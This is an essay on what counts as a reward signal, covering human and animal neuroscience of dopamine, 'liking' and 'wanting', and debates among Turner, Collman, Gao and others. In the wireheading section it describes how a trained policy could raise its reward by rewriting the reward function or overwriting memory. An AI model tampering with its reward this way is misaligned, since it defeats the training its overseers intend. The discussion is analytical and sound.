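Electrodes on the scalp pick up a positive change in voltage about a quarter of a second after someone learns that they have won or answered correctly. Researchers call this the reward positivity and have usually treated it as a sign of reward prediction errors, whether the outcome was better or worse than expected. In their review, *The Reward Positivity Signals a Goal Prediction Error*, James Cavanagh and Clay Holroyd argue that it responds only to outcomes that are better than expected, and that "better" means closer to a goal rather than more pleasant.

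Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Distinguishes Instant Treats from Long-Term Triumphs* gives Cavanagh's example of someone in a burger restaurant who chooses water over a sugary drink. The sugar is the reward, and the goal is to be healthy. Rewards and goals usually coincide, so researchers have had little reason to separate them.

Tunison, Sylvain and colleagues (2019), in *No Money, No Problem*, found a larger wave after wins than after losses in a gambling game with no money at stake. This fits the review, but a win on a screen could also be a learned sign of approval. Researchers could run a stronger test by making an unpleasant drink the goal and a pleasant one the failure, then checking which produces the wave.

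Even if the review is right about goals, the wave would not be a reward signal, because it behaves like δ. *The Reward Positivity Tracks Positive Reward Prediction Errors From Feedback to Cues* (2026) found that as people learned what the cues predicted, the wave shrank in response to feedback and appeared in response to the cues. If δ is computed from goals, the reward term in it must depend on goals too, and the wave is useful mainly as evidence of that.

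Some evidence suggests that the brain wave linked to goal completion arises in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. *Lesions of anterior cingulate cortex disrupt an electrophysiological signature of goal completion* (2026) recorded the wave in 68 people with frontal damage after a stroke. It was weaker in those with damage to a particular part of this region. The study does not show whether losing the wave impairs learning.

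### Is money a reward or a prediction?

People work for money, and researchers routinely use it as a reward. Its effect on behaviour has at least three possible explanations. People may think ahead to what the money will buy. They may have a stored value for money, like that of a tone that predicts juice. Or money may have become a reward in its own right, so that getting it trains behaviour whatever follows.

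Rigoli describes a 2005 experiment by Parkinson and colleagues that bears on the first explanation. Rats learned that a cue came before sugar water. The researchers then made the sugar water unattractive by pairing it with a drug that causes sickness. When the rats later had a lever that produced only the cue, they still pressed it. If they had wanted the cue only as a step towards sugar water, they should have stopped.

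Rigoli concludes that the cue had become an end in itself and entered the rats' reward function. But Rigoli uses "reward function" to mean the numbers a planner attaches to outcomes, not the signal that trains the planner. A stored value would also have survived the treatment, because the rats had not encountered the cue since the sugar water became unattractive and so had no chance to update that value. Rigoli considers it too strict to exclude stored values from a reward function by definition, but the two explanations still make different predictions.

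Suppose a token has a value of 1 but stops buying anything. If this value is only a prediction, the step after receiving the token gives δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value falls to 0.5, then to 0.25, and soon the token will not train anything. If the token itself brings a reward of 1, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the token can go on training new behaviour indefinitely. (This assumes that no penalty follows to cancel the reward. Otherwise the two cases could produce the same errors, as in the example of the tone and the food.)

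Rigoli reports that learned rewards gradually stop motivating animals when no innate reward accompanies them, which favours the stored-prediction account. But in simpler conditioning experiments, a response that has disappeared can return in another place or after a delay, so the animal may have learned only that the cue is worthless in that place and at that time. Nobody has systematically studied whether learned rewards recover in the same way.

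Some human values seem to last much longer. People acquire most of their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and largely keep them. Rigoli suggests that learned ends in general may form early and then resist change. If so, they would be more like a songbird's lasting memory of its tutor's song than like the value of a token, which can change.

### When innate circuits return the guess

Byrnes has proposed a mechanism that makes reward and value even harder to separate. A predictor in the striatum estimates how good the present situation or plan is, and innate circuits send back a correcting signal, as with the taste of salt. When those circuits detect something they can evaluate, such as warmth or pain, they send their own evaluation, which Byrnes calls an override. When they have no strong evidence either way, they send the predictor's estimate back unchanged.

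Byrnes gives the example of feeling cold downstairs and thinking of a sweater in an upstairs room. Walking there takes about 30 seconds and doesn't warm the person. The person keeps walking because the predictor estimates that the plan is good and the brainstem has no signal that contradicts this. Once the sweater is on, the brainstem detects the warmth and produces its own evaluation. The idea of fetching the sweater was present throughout, so the predictor can link the warmth directly to the idea instead of tracing it back through each stage of the walk.

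Let G be the innate verdict. During an override, the error is

δ = G − V(s).

When the guess is used as feedback instead, the error is V(s′) − V(s), the temporal-difference error with no reward and no discounting. This error is 0 as long as the guess stays the same.

In Byrnes's version, value is closer to a forecast of the next verdict than to a sum of future rewards. He prefers this partly because, looking back, a stubbed toe that hurt for 40 seconds doesn't seem twice as bad as one that hurt for 20. He does not claim conclusive evidence for the circuit.

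We can force an override into the textbook formula by setting r = G − V(s′). Suppose G is always 5 for the sweater. When the predicted value of the next moment, V(s′), is 0, r is 5. Once learning has raised that prediction to 5, r is 0. So r, the usual reward term, changes with learning even though the sweater is just as warm. G is the better candidate for the reward signal because learning doesn't change it.

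The same fibres could then carry a reward at one moment and a value at the next. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare the fibres' responses before and after training. The response to warmth should stay the same, while the fibres' activity as the person walks upstairs should grow as the person learns where the sweater is.

This account also weakens the test for money. Suppose someone's savings have a value of 10 and nothing happens for a while. With a discount factor of 0.9, the temporal-difference rule gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, so the value shrinks over time. If the guess instead comes back unchanged, the error is 0 and the value stays at 10, so someone could value savings for decades even if money was never a reward in its own right.

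A better test would lower the learned value and see what restores it. Researchers could train rats to work for tokens they can exchange for food, then silence dopamine neurons just after each token arrives until the rats lose interest. Some rats would then receive tokens they can't exchange, while a control group would only wait, because old responses can return with time alone. If tokens had become rewards in themselves, receiving them should restore their value. If they had only a stored value, that value should stay low until the rats exchanged them for food again.

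### What remains of the second condition

The second condition allows for the finch's learned standard, but it is too strict when applied over a lifetime. Suppose the newcomer enjoys company and so learns to spend Sundays with a friend who bakes. After a year, the newcomer has adopted the friend's standards for bread. The reward of company thus drove learning that changed what the newcomer counts as a good roll.

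A weaker form of the condition still holds. While a signal is driving some piece of learning, that learning must not change how the signal scores an outcome. To apply this condition, a researcher has to specify the learning and the period, then present the same outcome at the beginning and end of that period, with the animal's needs and goals unchanged. For example, the same finch syllable should score as an equally good match to the tutor's song both times, even though the dopamine response to it will have shrunk.

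This form still excludes a goal that shifts with experience. If the newcomer finds only dry rolls for a month and decides that a dry roll is good enough, the score becomes partly a prediction of what the local bakeries can offer.

It also makes the border between reward and value depend on the time scale. A token's learned value may hardly change over an afternoon, and in that time it can train a new habit much as a reward would. But if the token buys nothing for a month, the learner can find out that it is worthless, which shows that its value was a prediction.

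## Learning, wanting and pleasure pulled apart

The four conditions for a reward signal don't mention pleasure, although most people mean pleasure when they call something rewarding. Schultz describes three functions of reward: rewards make animals learn, they attract animals to approach them and choose them over other things, and they produce positive emotions, above all pleasure. He calls these functions closely interwoven, but counts anything that serves even one of them as a reward.

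These are functions of rewarding outcomes, such as the roll, not of brain signals. The roll could have all three effects through one signal or through several. If there is only one, anything that raises or lowers it should change learning, choice and pleasure together. The temporal-difference algorithm gives some reason to doubt that there is only one. It uses δ for training, many programs use values to choose between actions, and no term stands for pleasure.

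### How to measure enjoyment in a rat

Researchers can see whether a rat learns or approaches something, but not whether it feels pleasure. Schultz points out that heart rate, skin resistance and pupil size change with many emotions. Some things people enjoy may attract animals through innate mechanisms, without any pleasure.

The psychologist Kent Berridge uses facial reactions to measure pleasure. Sweet tastes make human babies lick their lips, and bitter tastes make them gape. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, report that apes, monkeys and rats react in similar ways. Researchers can therefore put a little liquid into a rat's mouth and count its reactions, even if the rat would never have sought the liquid out.

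Robinson and Berridge call these reactions "liking", with quotation marks to separate them from the conscious pleasure that people report. They use "wanting", or incentive salience, for the pull that a reward or a cue for it exerts on an animal. Researchers measure this pull by how much an animal eats or how hard it works. Facial reactions are mostly useful for tastes, and nobody can confirm that a rat licking its lips feels anything, but they give researchers a measure of enjoyment that doesn't depend on what the rat chooses.

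### Eating more without enjoying it more

An electric current in the lateral hypothalamus can make a rat start eating. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reported that every rat that ate in response to the current also worked hard to switch it on. One natural explanation was that the current made food taste better.

In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested this by stimulating rats in the same region while sugar water or bitter quinine was in their mouths. According to the review *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, the rats ate over four times as much food during stimulation, but their positive reactions to sugar did not increase. If anything, they showed more disgust. The current had raised "wanting" without raising "liking". A rat that works to switch on a current, as Olds and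 Milner's rats did, may therefore not be enjoying it.

"Liking" is harder to raise. Berridge's laboratory could raise it only at a few small sites, which it calls hedonic hotspots. One of them, in the rat's nucleus accumbens, has a volume of about one cubic millimetre. An opioid drug injected there increased "liking" reactions to sweetness about threefold. Elsewhere in the same region, the drug could make rats eat more without increasing those reactions. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* contrasts this small, fragile circuit with the large dopamine system behind "wanting", and suggests that the difference may help explain why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

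### Animals without dopamine

In the 1980s most researchers thought dopamine produced pleasure, and Robinson and Berridge initially agreed. Berridge and colleagues then used a toxin to destroy 98 to 99% of the dopamine in rats' nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum. These rats never ate or drank voluntarily, but they still showed normal "liking" when someone put a sweet solution into their mouths. They could also learn to dislike the taste, and gaped at it after the researchers had trained them to associate it with something unpleasant.

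Extra dopamine increases "wanting" but not "liking". *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes mice with a mutation that raises dopamine between cells by 70%. They set off down a runway towards a sweet reward sooner than normal mice and paused less on the way, but showed no more "liking" when they tasted sugar.

Richard Palmiter's laboratory bred mice that cannot make dopamine. They starve to death even when food is available unless researchers give them L-dopa, which the brain turns into dopamine. In *Reward without dopamine*, Cannon and Palmiter (2003) let these mice choose between water and sugar water. Without dopamine, the mice began fewer bouts of licking than normal mice and drank less overall, but they clearly preferred the sugar water. They also preferred saccharin, which has no calories. Once they started drinking something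 sweet, they licked faster and for longer than normal mice.

Cannon and Palmiter concluded that mice do not need dopamine to find sweetness rewarding. But a mouse innately attracted to sweetness may need to learn very little to prefer the sweet bottle. In *Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards* (2005), Siobhan Robinson (not Berridge's co-author Terry Robinson), Sandstrom and colleagues gave mice a harder task, a T-maze with food in one arm. Mice without dopamine hardly move, so the researchers gave them caffeine.

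The caffeinated mice kept choosing an arm at random, although they ate the food whenever they found it. When the researchers later gave them L-dopa, the mice chose the correct arm on the first day. They must have learned where the food was while they had no dopamine, without acting on it.

The same laboratory soon found a limit to this. Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues (2006), in *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning*, gave mice two levers, only one of which delivered food. Five mice received L-dopa before each of 12 daily sessions, and five received caffeine. Only the mice on L-dopa came to prefer the lever that delivered food. When the caffeine group then received L-dopa, it developed the preference gradually over further sessions, though somewhat faster than the first group had. These mice may therefore have learned something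 while on caffeine, but clearly not the whole task.

The mice without dopamine may have failed because too much time passed between pressing the lever and finding the food for them to connect the two. They wandered around the box before they came across the food, whereas mice on L-dopa collected it in less than five seconds on average. Another possibility is that this kind of learning needs a burst of dopamine. An experiment with five mice in each group cannot separate these explanations.

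These results show that an animal can enjoy a reward and know where it is without going to get it. They are compatible with the optogenetic experiments in which extra dopamine caused learning, because a brain can have several ways of learning about food, only some of which need dopamine.

### Working for a dose that feels like nothing

A stricter test is possible in people because they can report what they feel. Lamb, Preston and colleagues (1991), in *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts*, studied five volunteers who had a history of injecting heroin. Each weekday, a volunteer could earn one injection by pressing a lever 3,000 times, and a light came on briefly after every 100 presses. The dose stayed the same for a week, and the volunteers rated its effects.

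| Injection | Did they keep working for it? | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | No | No drug effect to compare |
| 3.75 mg of morphine | Four of the five did | No different from placebo |
| 7.5 or 15 mg | All five did | Inconsistent effects |
| 30 mg | All five did | They liked it and recognised it as "dope" |

Four people therefore did a lot of tedious work for an injection they could not tell from a placebo. They would not work for the placebo itself, so they weren't just hoping for morphine. The small dose was a reinforcer in Skinner's sense, and Lamb and colleagues concluded that opioid reinforcement does not have to come from euphoria.

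There were only five volunteers, though, and a questionnaire can miss a faint sense of comfort. Small doses also seem to have a weak effect. Heishman, Schuh and Schuster (2000), in *Reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in human opioid abusers*, let five men work for either morphine or money. When the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2 for each completed set of presses, the men worked less for the smallest dose that had been effective, but not for the largest. The small dose may therefore be weakly reinforcing and produce a feeling just too faint to report.

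A study of cocaine users makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Robinson and Berridge describe how the users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. The users said both buttons were worthless and insisted they had tried them equally often, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. They were unaware of any pleasure and wrong about their own behaviour, which is hard to explain if a faint but conscious feeling was guiding them.

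Robinson and Berridge think that the gap between "wanting" and "liking" widens in addiction. In their theory, repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems respond more strongly to drug cues, and this can last for years after they stop. Many of these people crave their drug more but enjoy it no more than before, or less. If dopamine produced pleasure, they should enjoy the drug more and be satisfied with less of it.

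### Two replies from the learning side

Schultz rejects the term "incentive salience" because he thinks it conflicts with what researchers now know about dopamine and learning. He says the term dates from before they had separated two parts of the dopamine response. A brief early part reflects the physical impact of a stimulus, such as its loudness, and a later part signals the prediction error. Schultz (2015) also notes in *Reward* that stimulating dopamine neurons produces learning, approach and preference, so a single signal could serve the first two of his three reward functions.

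On this account, "wanting" is mostly learned value. A cue that predicts food gains value, so animals approach it. The account can also explain why people crave drugs that they no longer enjoy. In 2004 David Redish proposed that drugs such as cocaine raise dopamine directly, and so add to the prediction error δ on every use, however well the person predicts the drug. Since learning can never cancel this error, the drug's value keeps rising, whether or not the person enjoys it.

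But learned value does not explain everything. Rats that had been short of salt for a day approached the salt lever before they could learn that salt now tasted good. The mice in the T-maze knew where the food was but did not go there until they had dopamine. Dopamine therefore seems both to train behaviour and to turn what an animal already knows into action. Robinson and Berridge's case against dopamine as the source of pleasure is stronger than the case against its role in learning.

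Peter Dayan, a theorist of reinforcement learning, accepts the distinction between "liking" and "wanting" and tries to explain why a learning animal would need both. A meal is good for an animal because of its nutrients, but the gut takes a long time to measure them, and by then the animal has done many other things. In *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, Dayan (2022) suggests that "liking" is the brain's quick guess at the food's worth, based on taste and smell, which it withdraws once the gut has measured the nutrients.

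This works the same way as the hints Ng and colleagues added to a program's rewards. Let Φ be the guess, which lasts from the first taste until digestion. Without discounting, the animal gains Φ when it tastes the food and loses Φ when the guess ends. Suppose sugar and a bland but nourishing porridge are each worth 1 to the body, and a sweetener is worth 0.

| Food | At the first taste | After digestion | Total |
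|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 |
| Sweetener | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Porridge | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |

The guess affects how quickly the animal learns but not what it eventually learns. In Dayan's simulations, food appeared on 30% of trials and its benefit arrived ten steps later. A program without the guess was slow to learn the value of the starting situation, while one with an accurate guess learned it much faster. When the guess faded before digestion had finished, the learned value rose quickly, dipped for a while and then recovered.

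If Dayan is right, the reward term, r, comes from the gut, and the pleasure of a sweet taste helps to train behaviour without adding to the total reward. This fits experiments in which an animal tastes one food while a tube delivers another to its stomach. In the long run, what reaches the stomach largely determines how much the animal eats. But Dayan supports the theory with simulations and doesn't test whether the brain withdraws its guesses in this way.

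### Happiness and prediction errors

"Liking" is an immediate reaction to a taste, but positive emotion also includes how happy someone feels from one minute to the next. In 2014 Robb Rutledge and colleagues asked people to choose repeatedly between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble, and to rate their current happiness every few choices. Twenty-six people did this in the laboratory, and 18,420 played a version on their phones.

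A weighted sum of recent certain rewards, recent expectations and recent prediction errors, with older events counting less, explained the participants' happiness, while their total earnings did not. Suppose someone accepts an even chance of winning £2 or nothing. The gamble is worth £1 on average, so winning nothing gives an error of 0 − 1 = −1. An even chance of losing £2 or nothing is worth −£1 on average, so losing nothing gives an error of 0 − (−1) = 1. As long as errors count for more than expectations, ending with nothing lowers happiness after the first gamble and raises it after the second. Brain scans showed that activity in the striatum depended on the same quantities.

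This suggests that happiness depends more on the error, δ, than on the reward, r. It also fits a remark in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (Schultz, 2010) that an unchanging reward stops activating dopamine neurons, which may be why people always seem to need more.

Later experiments support a link between happiness and learning, but suggest that it involves a different prediction error. In 2020 Bastien Blain and Rutledge had people learn which of two options was more likely to win, while the size of the prize varied independently. If an option wins 30% of the time, a win gives an error of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 in the predicted probability, whatever the prize. Happiness followed this error rather than the ordinary reward prediction error, which also depends on the size of the prize. Prize size was irrelevant to learning which option was more likely to win, and it seemed not to affect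 happiness either.

The evidence on dopamine's role in these feelings is mixed. Robinson and Berridge cite studies in which lowering people's dopamine reduced how much they wanted drugs and other rewards but not how much they liked them. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, also rate milkshakes as highly as other people do. But Rutledge and colleagues reported in 2015 that L-dopa made people happier after some wins, and Laura Ferreri and colleagues found in 2019 that it increased pleasure in music. Dopamine may well contribute to some pleasures but not others.

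A happiness rating also doesn't measure every pleasure. After buying the same excellent roll for a year, the newcomer knows exactly how good it will taste and gets no prediction error from it, but probably still enjoys it.

### What a hedonist pursues

The morphine volunteers learned to work for something that gave them no pleasure they could report, so a signal can train a person without pleasing them. Someone who cares little about pleasure may therefore still be pursuing their reward signal. Turner infers that people who aren't hedonists are misaligned with their reward systems, but this assumes that pleasure is what the system scores, or at least that it comes with a high score.

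Schultz counts maternal care among the few rewards that seem to be innate even though they are neither pleasant nor necessary for the body. His example is a parent who gets up at five in the morning, for the fifth time that night, because the baby is crying. If he is right, the parent is behaving just as an innate reward signal would train a parent to behave, rather than seeking pleasure.

A hedonist may not be pursuing the reward signal either. Suppose the newcomer could press one of two buttons. The training button activates the brain's reward signal for food without causing any feeling. The pleasure button gives the enjoyment of a good roll without training anything. A hedonist would press the pleasure button, and only someone who wanted the signal for its own sake would press the training button.

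Turner's other argument, based on people's refusal to wirehead, doesn't depend on pleasure, so the evidence on "liking" and "wanting" doesn't weaken it. That evidence also extends the argument to hedonists. If the reward circuitry's objective is its own activation, a hedonist who wants enjoyment rather than activation is as misaligned with that objective as the tired parent.

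## Whether calling something the reward is arbitrary

Suppose researchers found a signal in the hypothalamus that met all four conditions for a reward signal. Collman could still object to calling it "the reward", because the word comes from a field in which people build agents to get as much reward as possible. His main argument, spread over several comments, has three premises and a conclusion:

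1. The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, where designers train agents to maximise total discounted reward.
2. Human brains do not maximise any signal of this kind and do not learn to.
3. Natural selection favoured innate signals for the effects they actually had on animals, not for the effects they would have had on animals that maximised them.
4. Calling a brain signal "the reward" therefore does not imply that maximising it is anyone's objective, so people who fail to maximise it are not misaligned with anything.

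Collman also concluded that calling such a signal "the reward" misplaces the label. Both this conclusion and his case for calling the label arbitrary depend on the further assumption that a signal deserves the name if and only if something maximises it or somebody intends it to be maximised.

### Do artificial agents maximise reward?

Designers usually want an agent to maximise its reward, but Turner argued in his 2022 essay that trained agents generally neither do this nor try to. Value iteration, an algorithm that would find the best behaviour under ideal conditions, keeps a table of the value of every situation and repeatedly updates each value using the values of the situations that can follow.

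Turner's example is an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. Suppose the drug gives a reward of 100 but is twenty steps away, while a good roll gives 8 and is one step away. With a discount factor of 0.9, the drug is worth 100 × 0.9²⁰, or about 12.2, and the roll is worth 8 × 0.9, or 7.2. After enough passes through the table, the newcomer sets off for the drug.

Those conditions require the algorithm to cover every situation. A newcomer who has never tried the drug has no reward of 100 to pass back, so he keeps buying rolls. Turner points out that a machine that tried every action would quickly destroy itself, so capable agents will not explore that way.

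Maximisation by the learner cannot be what makes a signal a reward. Many reinforcement learning programs do not maximise their reward, yet anyone can point to the line of code that outputs it.

Collman's fallback was to ask only whether a system would come to maximise the signal given enough learning under suitable conditions. But whether a program passes this test can depend on settings that have nothing to do with its reward. Suppose a programmer switches off random exploration in a program that would otherwise have found the best behaviour. The program may now keep choosing a mediocre bakery forever. The line that outputs the reward is unchanged and still trains the program, so it would be odd to say that it stopped being a reward function because the programmer changed a different line.

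Turner's reply does not rule out reward maximisation. He accepts that AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a planning agent, maximises reward by design. Real agents that plan might also come closer to maximising reward than the ones his essay covers.

### What a circuit scores and what its owner wants

In Turner's lollipop example, the same sugar circuit leads one child to want lollipops and another to want chocolate.

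Pope and Turner explain how this could happen with a similar example, in which a baby sees a pouch of juice, reaches for it and drinks. The sugar signal then strengthens the thoughts and movements that led to the drink. Those concerned the pouch and the juice, not the circuit, which the baby knows nothing about. As the baby learns where things are in the room, the tendency to turn around to find a pouch also gets stronger. So the baby ends up wanting juice rather than activity in the circuit.

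Turner compares this with a robot that gets a reward for putting away rubbish in a blue room. Few people would expect the robot to start out planning how to make walls blue, and in 2022 he saw no more reason to expect it to plan how to get reward. He has since conceded that language models might think about reward early in such training, because they have already learned from a great deal of text. That reason doesn't apply to a baby, which has read nothing about its own brain.

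An experiment could separate the circuit's rule from the child's wants. Suppose someone secretly replaces the child's lollipops with identical-looking ones that contain no sugar and do not taste sweet. The child should want the first one as much as ever, then gradually lose interest because the circuit no longer responds. We can use the rule to predict how the child's wants will change, whereas we can't use in-the-moment reward to predict anything beyond the choice it is supposed to explain. The label "reward" therefore has some predictive content even if we never decide what the circuit's objective is.

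Turner and Collman tried to decide whether high reward is the objective, but they didn't need to. A bathroom scale turns weight into a number, and nobody has to decide whether its objective is a high number. Likewise, an innate circuit can turn a bodily state into a score that affects learning. We can agree with Collman that the label "reward" implies no objective and still use it.

### Why people refuse to wirehead

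Most people would probably refuse an electrode that kept a reward signal in their brain permanently high. Leo Gao, an AI alignment researcher who responded to Turner's essay, explains this by distinguishing a learning algorithm from the policy (the way of choosing actions) that it trains.

Inside a computer, the reward is a number stored in physical memory. Different policies could raise it by doing the intended task, rewriting the reward function, overwriting the memory or even making a transistor misfire. Gao argues that each of these policies pursues some fact about the world rather than "reward" as such. He expects a sufficiently powerful learning algorithm to find the policies that tamper with the number, because they score highest.

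Gao treats a person's innate reward circuitry as the algorithm and the rest of the brain as the policy. People identify with the policy, which has learned to care about things like rolls and friends and can foresee what an electrode would do. The innate circuitry responds only once the electrode is in place, and then it trains the person to want to keep it. Gao considers addiction a similar case, in which people fail to foresee how a drug will change what they want.

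Pope and Turner add that people's existing wants give them a reason to refuse the electrode. Someone who wants juice can predict that they would drink less of it after becoming a wireheader. We should therefore expect a refusal from a person whose reward signal trained them to want ordinary things before they heard of electrodes, so refusing isn't evidence that they have no reward signal.

Gao's account also raises a problem for Turner. Someone who wanted to maximise "the reward" would have to choose whether to stimulate the taste nerves, silence the hunger neurons, activate the dopamine neurons or directly change the connections in the striatum. Turner picks one stage of this process when he says the objective is the circuit's own activation. Picking another stage would change which behaviour counts as aligned.

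### Do people pursue reward, but badly?

Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist who has worked on dopamine and decisions, rejects the claim that people do not pursue reward. He thinks Turner's argument applies only to agents that act from habit, and notes that people plan when a decision is important. In his view, they choose the plan with the highest predicted reward but predict badly, because they imagine a few striking outcomes and roughly average how rewarding each one seems.

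Herd applies this to the experience machine, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that would give people any experiences they liked. People usually say they would refuse it. Herd suggests that the thought of abandoning their families is so vivid and unpleasant that it outweighs the promised pleasures. He expects more rational and capable people to pursue reward more consistently.

Lukas Gloor, who has written about how people form life goals, replied that any such effect must be weak, because many highly capable people give up reward for the things they care about most. He also thinks that serious hedonists undermine their own position. Someone who works for decades for the pleasure of a distant future self has to give up pleasure now, so they can evidently care about something else.

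Herd's account also combines two ways of planning that can lead to opposite choices. A planner can predict what the reward signal will be in the future, or can score an imagined future by the standards they have today. Suppose the newcomer gets an offer of an electrode, with these invented numbers:

| Plan | Predicted future signal | Score of the imagined future today |
|---|---|---|
| Live with the electrode switched on | 10 | −5 |
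| Eat good rolls with a friend | 8 | 8 |

A newcomer will accept the electrode if they plan by the first column of numbers and refuse it if they plan by the second. Refusing isn't a mistake, because the newcomer may know that the signal would reach 10. Herd argues that people refuse the experience machine because imagining using it feels bad, and that feeling belongs in the second column. If he is right, people are using their present scores to pursue things other than their future reward, rather than pursuing that reward badly.

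Some people may still plan partly by the first column. Turner thinks that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. That suggests they care somewhat about their own experience, though pleasure and the reward signal can differ. Collman is right that people do not maximise reward, but some may sometimes try to.

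### Signals that evolution kept for their effects

Turner accepted Collman's point about natural selection and called it part of his own argument. Suppose an innate signal rewarded every new sight. An animal that maximised the signal might die because it would never stop exploring to sleep, but the same signal might work well in an animal that tires and goes home. Evolution could keep the signal because only animals that tire ever had it.

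Engineers also choose rewards for their effects on a particular learner. The hints that Ng and his colleagues studied exist only to speed up learning, and Turner considers them the clearest exception to the idea that rewards reflect the designer's preferences. Nobody denies that these hints are rewards, so Collman's point about natural selection does not distinguish brains from programs.

Evolutionary history may support calling a particular signal the reward. If a sugar signal survived because animals that learned from it found more food, then its biological function is to train behaviour. A sensation or a motor command has a different function, even though nobody intended any animal to maximise any of the three.

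### Defining reward by the learning it causes

The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder define a reward as something that triggers a particular kind of learning, without mentioning maximisation. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2025) retells their example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer who steps back as his partner approaches. The partner smiles. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, the smile, or what it signifies, was a reward.

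Arpaly and Schroeder use this to explain desire. In their view, to want something for its own sake is to have a reward system that treats it as a reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes Schroeder's version as developing a theory that Fred Dretske published in 1988.

Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees, but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. If a desire were just a disposition to act, this man would want to turn on radios, which seems wrong. One attraction of Arpaly and Schroeder's theory is that it doesn't imply that he wants to. A teaching signal that strengthens behaviour without evaluating it, like the action prediction error in mice, might produce a person like this.

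Arpaly and Schroeder start with the job that people ordinarily give to desire, then look for what does that job in the brain. If one natural kind of system does it, desires are states of that system. If two unrelated systems do it, scientists should drop the concept, as with jade, which turned out to be two different minerals. They count a kind as real if scientists find it useful for correct explanation, prediction and control.

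This gives Collman the justification he asked for. The label would be wrong if the signals for food, warmth and company trained behaviour through mechanisms with nothing important in common. "Reward" would then be like "jade", which names two different minerals. Finding separate signals would not be enough to show this, since separate stones can be the same mineral.

Pober keeps the definition of reward but uses two examples to argue for a different theory of desire. Marge expects to hate frog legs, tries them to be polite and loves them. Homer buys a chocolate bar that he adored as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it much too sweet. On the original theory, Marge wanted frog legs (or something that tastes like them) all along, while Homer did not really want the chocolate bar. Pober thinks the opposite is true in both cases, so he identifies desire with expected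 reward instead of received reward. He also argues that a desire has to make someone try to get a thing, so it must be active before the thing arrives, and only the expectation of reward is active then.

The choice between these theories affects Turner's claim that people are misaligned with their reward systems. On the original theory, what people want for its own sake is whatever their reward system scores as a reward, so their basic wants cannot conflict with it, and they can only be wrong about what they want. On Pober's version, people can want things that their reward system will not score highly, as Homer did, at least until they learn better. Neither theory supports Turner's idea that the system's objective is its own activation, because in both a person wants the smile or the chocolate.

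The strongest objection to the theory is that it implies there are desires where there seem to be none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes different versions of this objection to Bratman, Brook and Latham. Under the theory, a creature that by its nature can neither move nor feel could still want sunny days, as long as it could represent the weather and learn in the way the theory requires. It could want them without enjoying them, minding clouds or tending to do anything about either. A defender has to say that our ordinary idea of desire is a poor guide to what desires are.

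This is a serious problem for a theory of desire but not for the definition of reward. The creature might have a signal that strengthened some trains of thought and weakened others. We could reasonably call that a reward signal without claiming that the creature wanted anything.

### Rewriting reward as expectation

Active inference is a theory of the brain intended to do without reward. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) start from the idea that an animal can survive only in a limited range of states. A fish out of water, for example, is in a very improbable state for a fish. Animals should therefore avoid surprise, which is large when an observation is improbable. An animal cannot calculate surprise directly, so it minimises an upper limit on it, called free energy. It can do this through perception, by changing its predictions, or through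 action, by changing what it senses.

Friston and colleagues demonstrated this with a standard problem in which a car has to park near the top of a hill. The car's engine is too weak to drive it straight up, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. A reinforcement learning program would get a reward at the top. Instead, they put their agent in a training world where artificial forces carried the car to the right place. The agent could not act during its 16 training trials, but it learned to expect the car to end up there. They then removed the forces and let the agent act. It backed up, climbed the hill and stayed there despite a simulated wind, because these actions made its sensations match its expectations. Friston and colleagues conclude that rewards are just sensory states that an agent visits often.

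The agent had no reward, but the researchers still set the goal by choosing where the car should end up and adjusting the forces in the training world until it went there. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* describes a later version of the problem in which the agent gets a cost function, which also comes from outside the agent.

Translating between reward and expectation takes one equation. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, define the utility of an observation o as the logarithm of p\*(o), the probability that the agent's preferences assign to it. To turn any set of rewards into preferences of this kind, one can set

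ln p\*(o) = r(o) − c,

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the newcomer can get only a good roll with a reward of 8 or a dry one with a reward of 2, c is about 8.0025. The good roll then has a preferred probability of 0.9975 and the dry roll 0.0025. Their logarithms are −0.0025 and −6.0025, which differ by 6, just as the rewards do.

Agents that use the two descriptions can behave very similarly. *Active inference* (2019) compared an active inference agent with a reinforcement learning agent that also tracked its uncertainty. When the researchers derived the active inference agent's preferences from a reward function, the two agents behaved almost identically.

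The match is not always exact, partly because active inference agents also favour actions that reduce their uncertainty. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) proved that the standard version can choose the actions that maximise reward when it plans one step ahead, but not further. A more elaborate version can do so over any finite number of steps. The agents differ in how they plan and explore, but in each case something specifies what is good.

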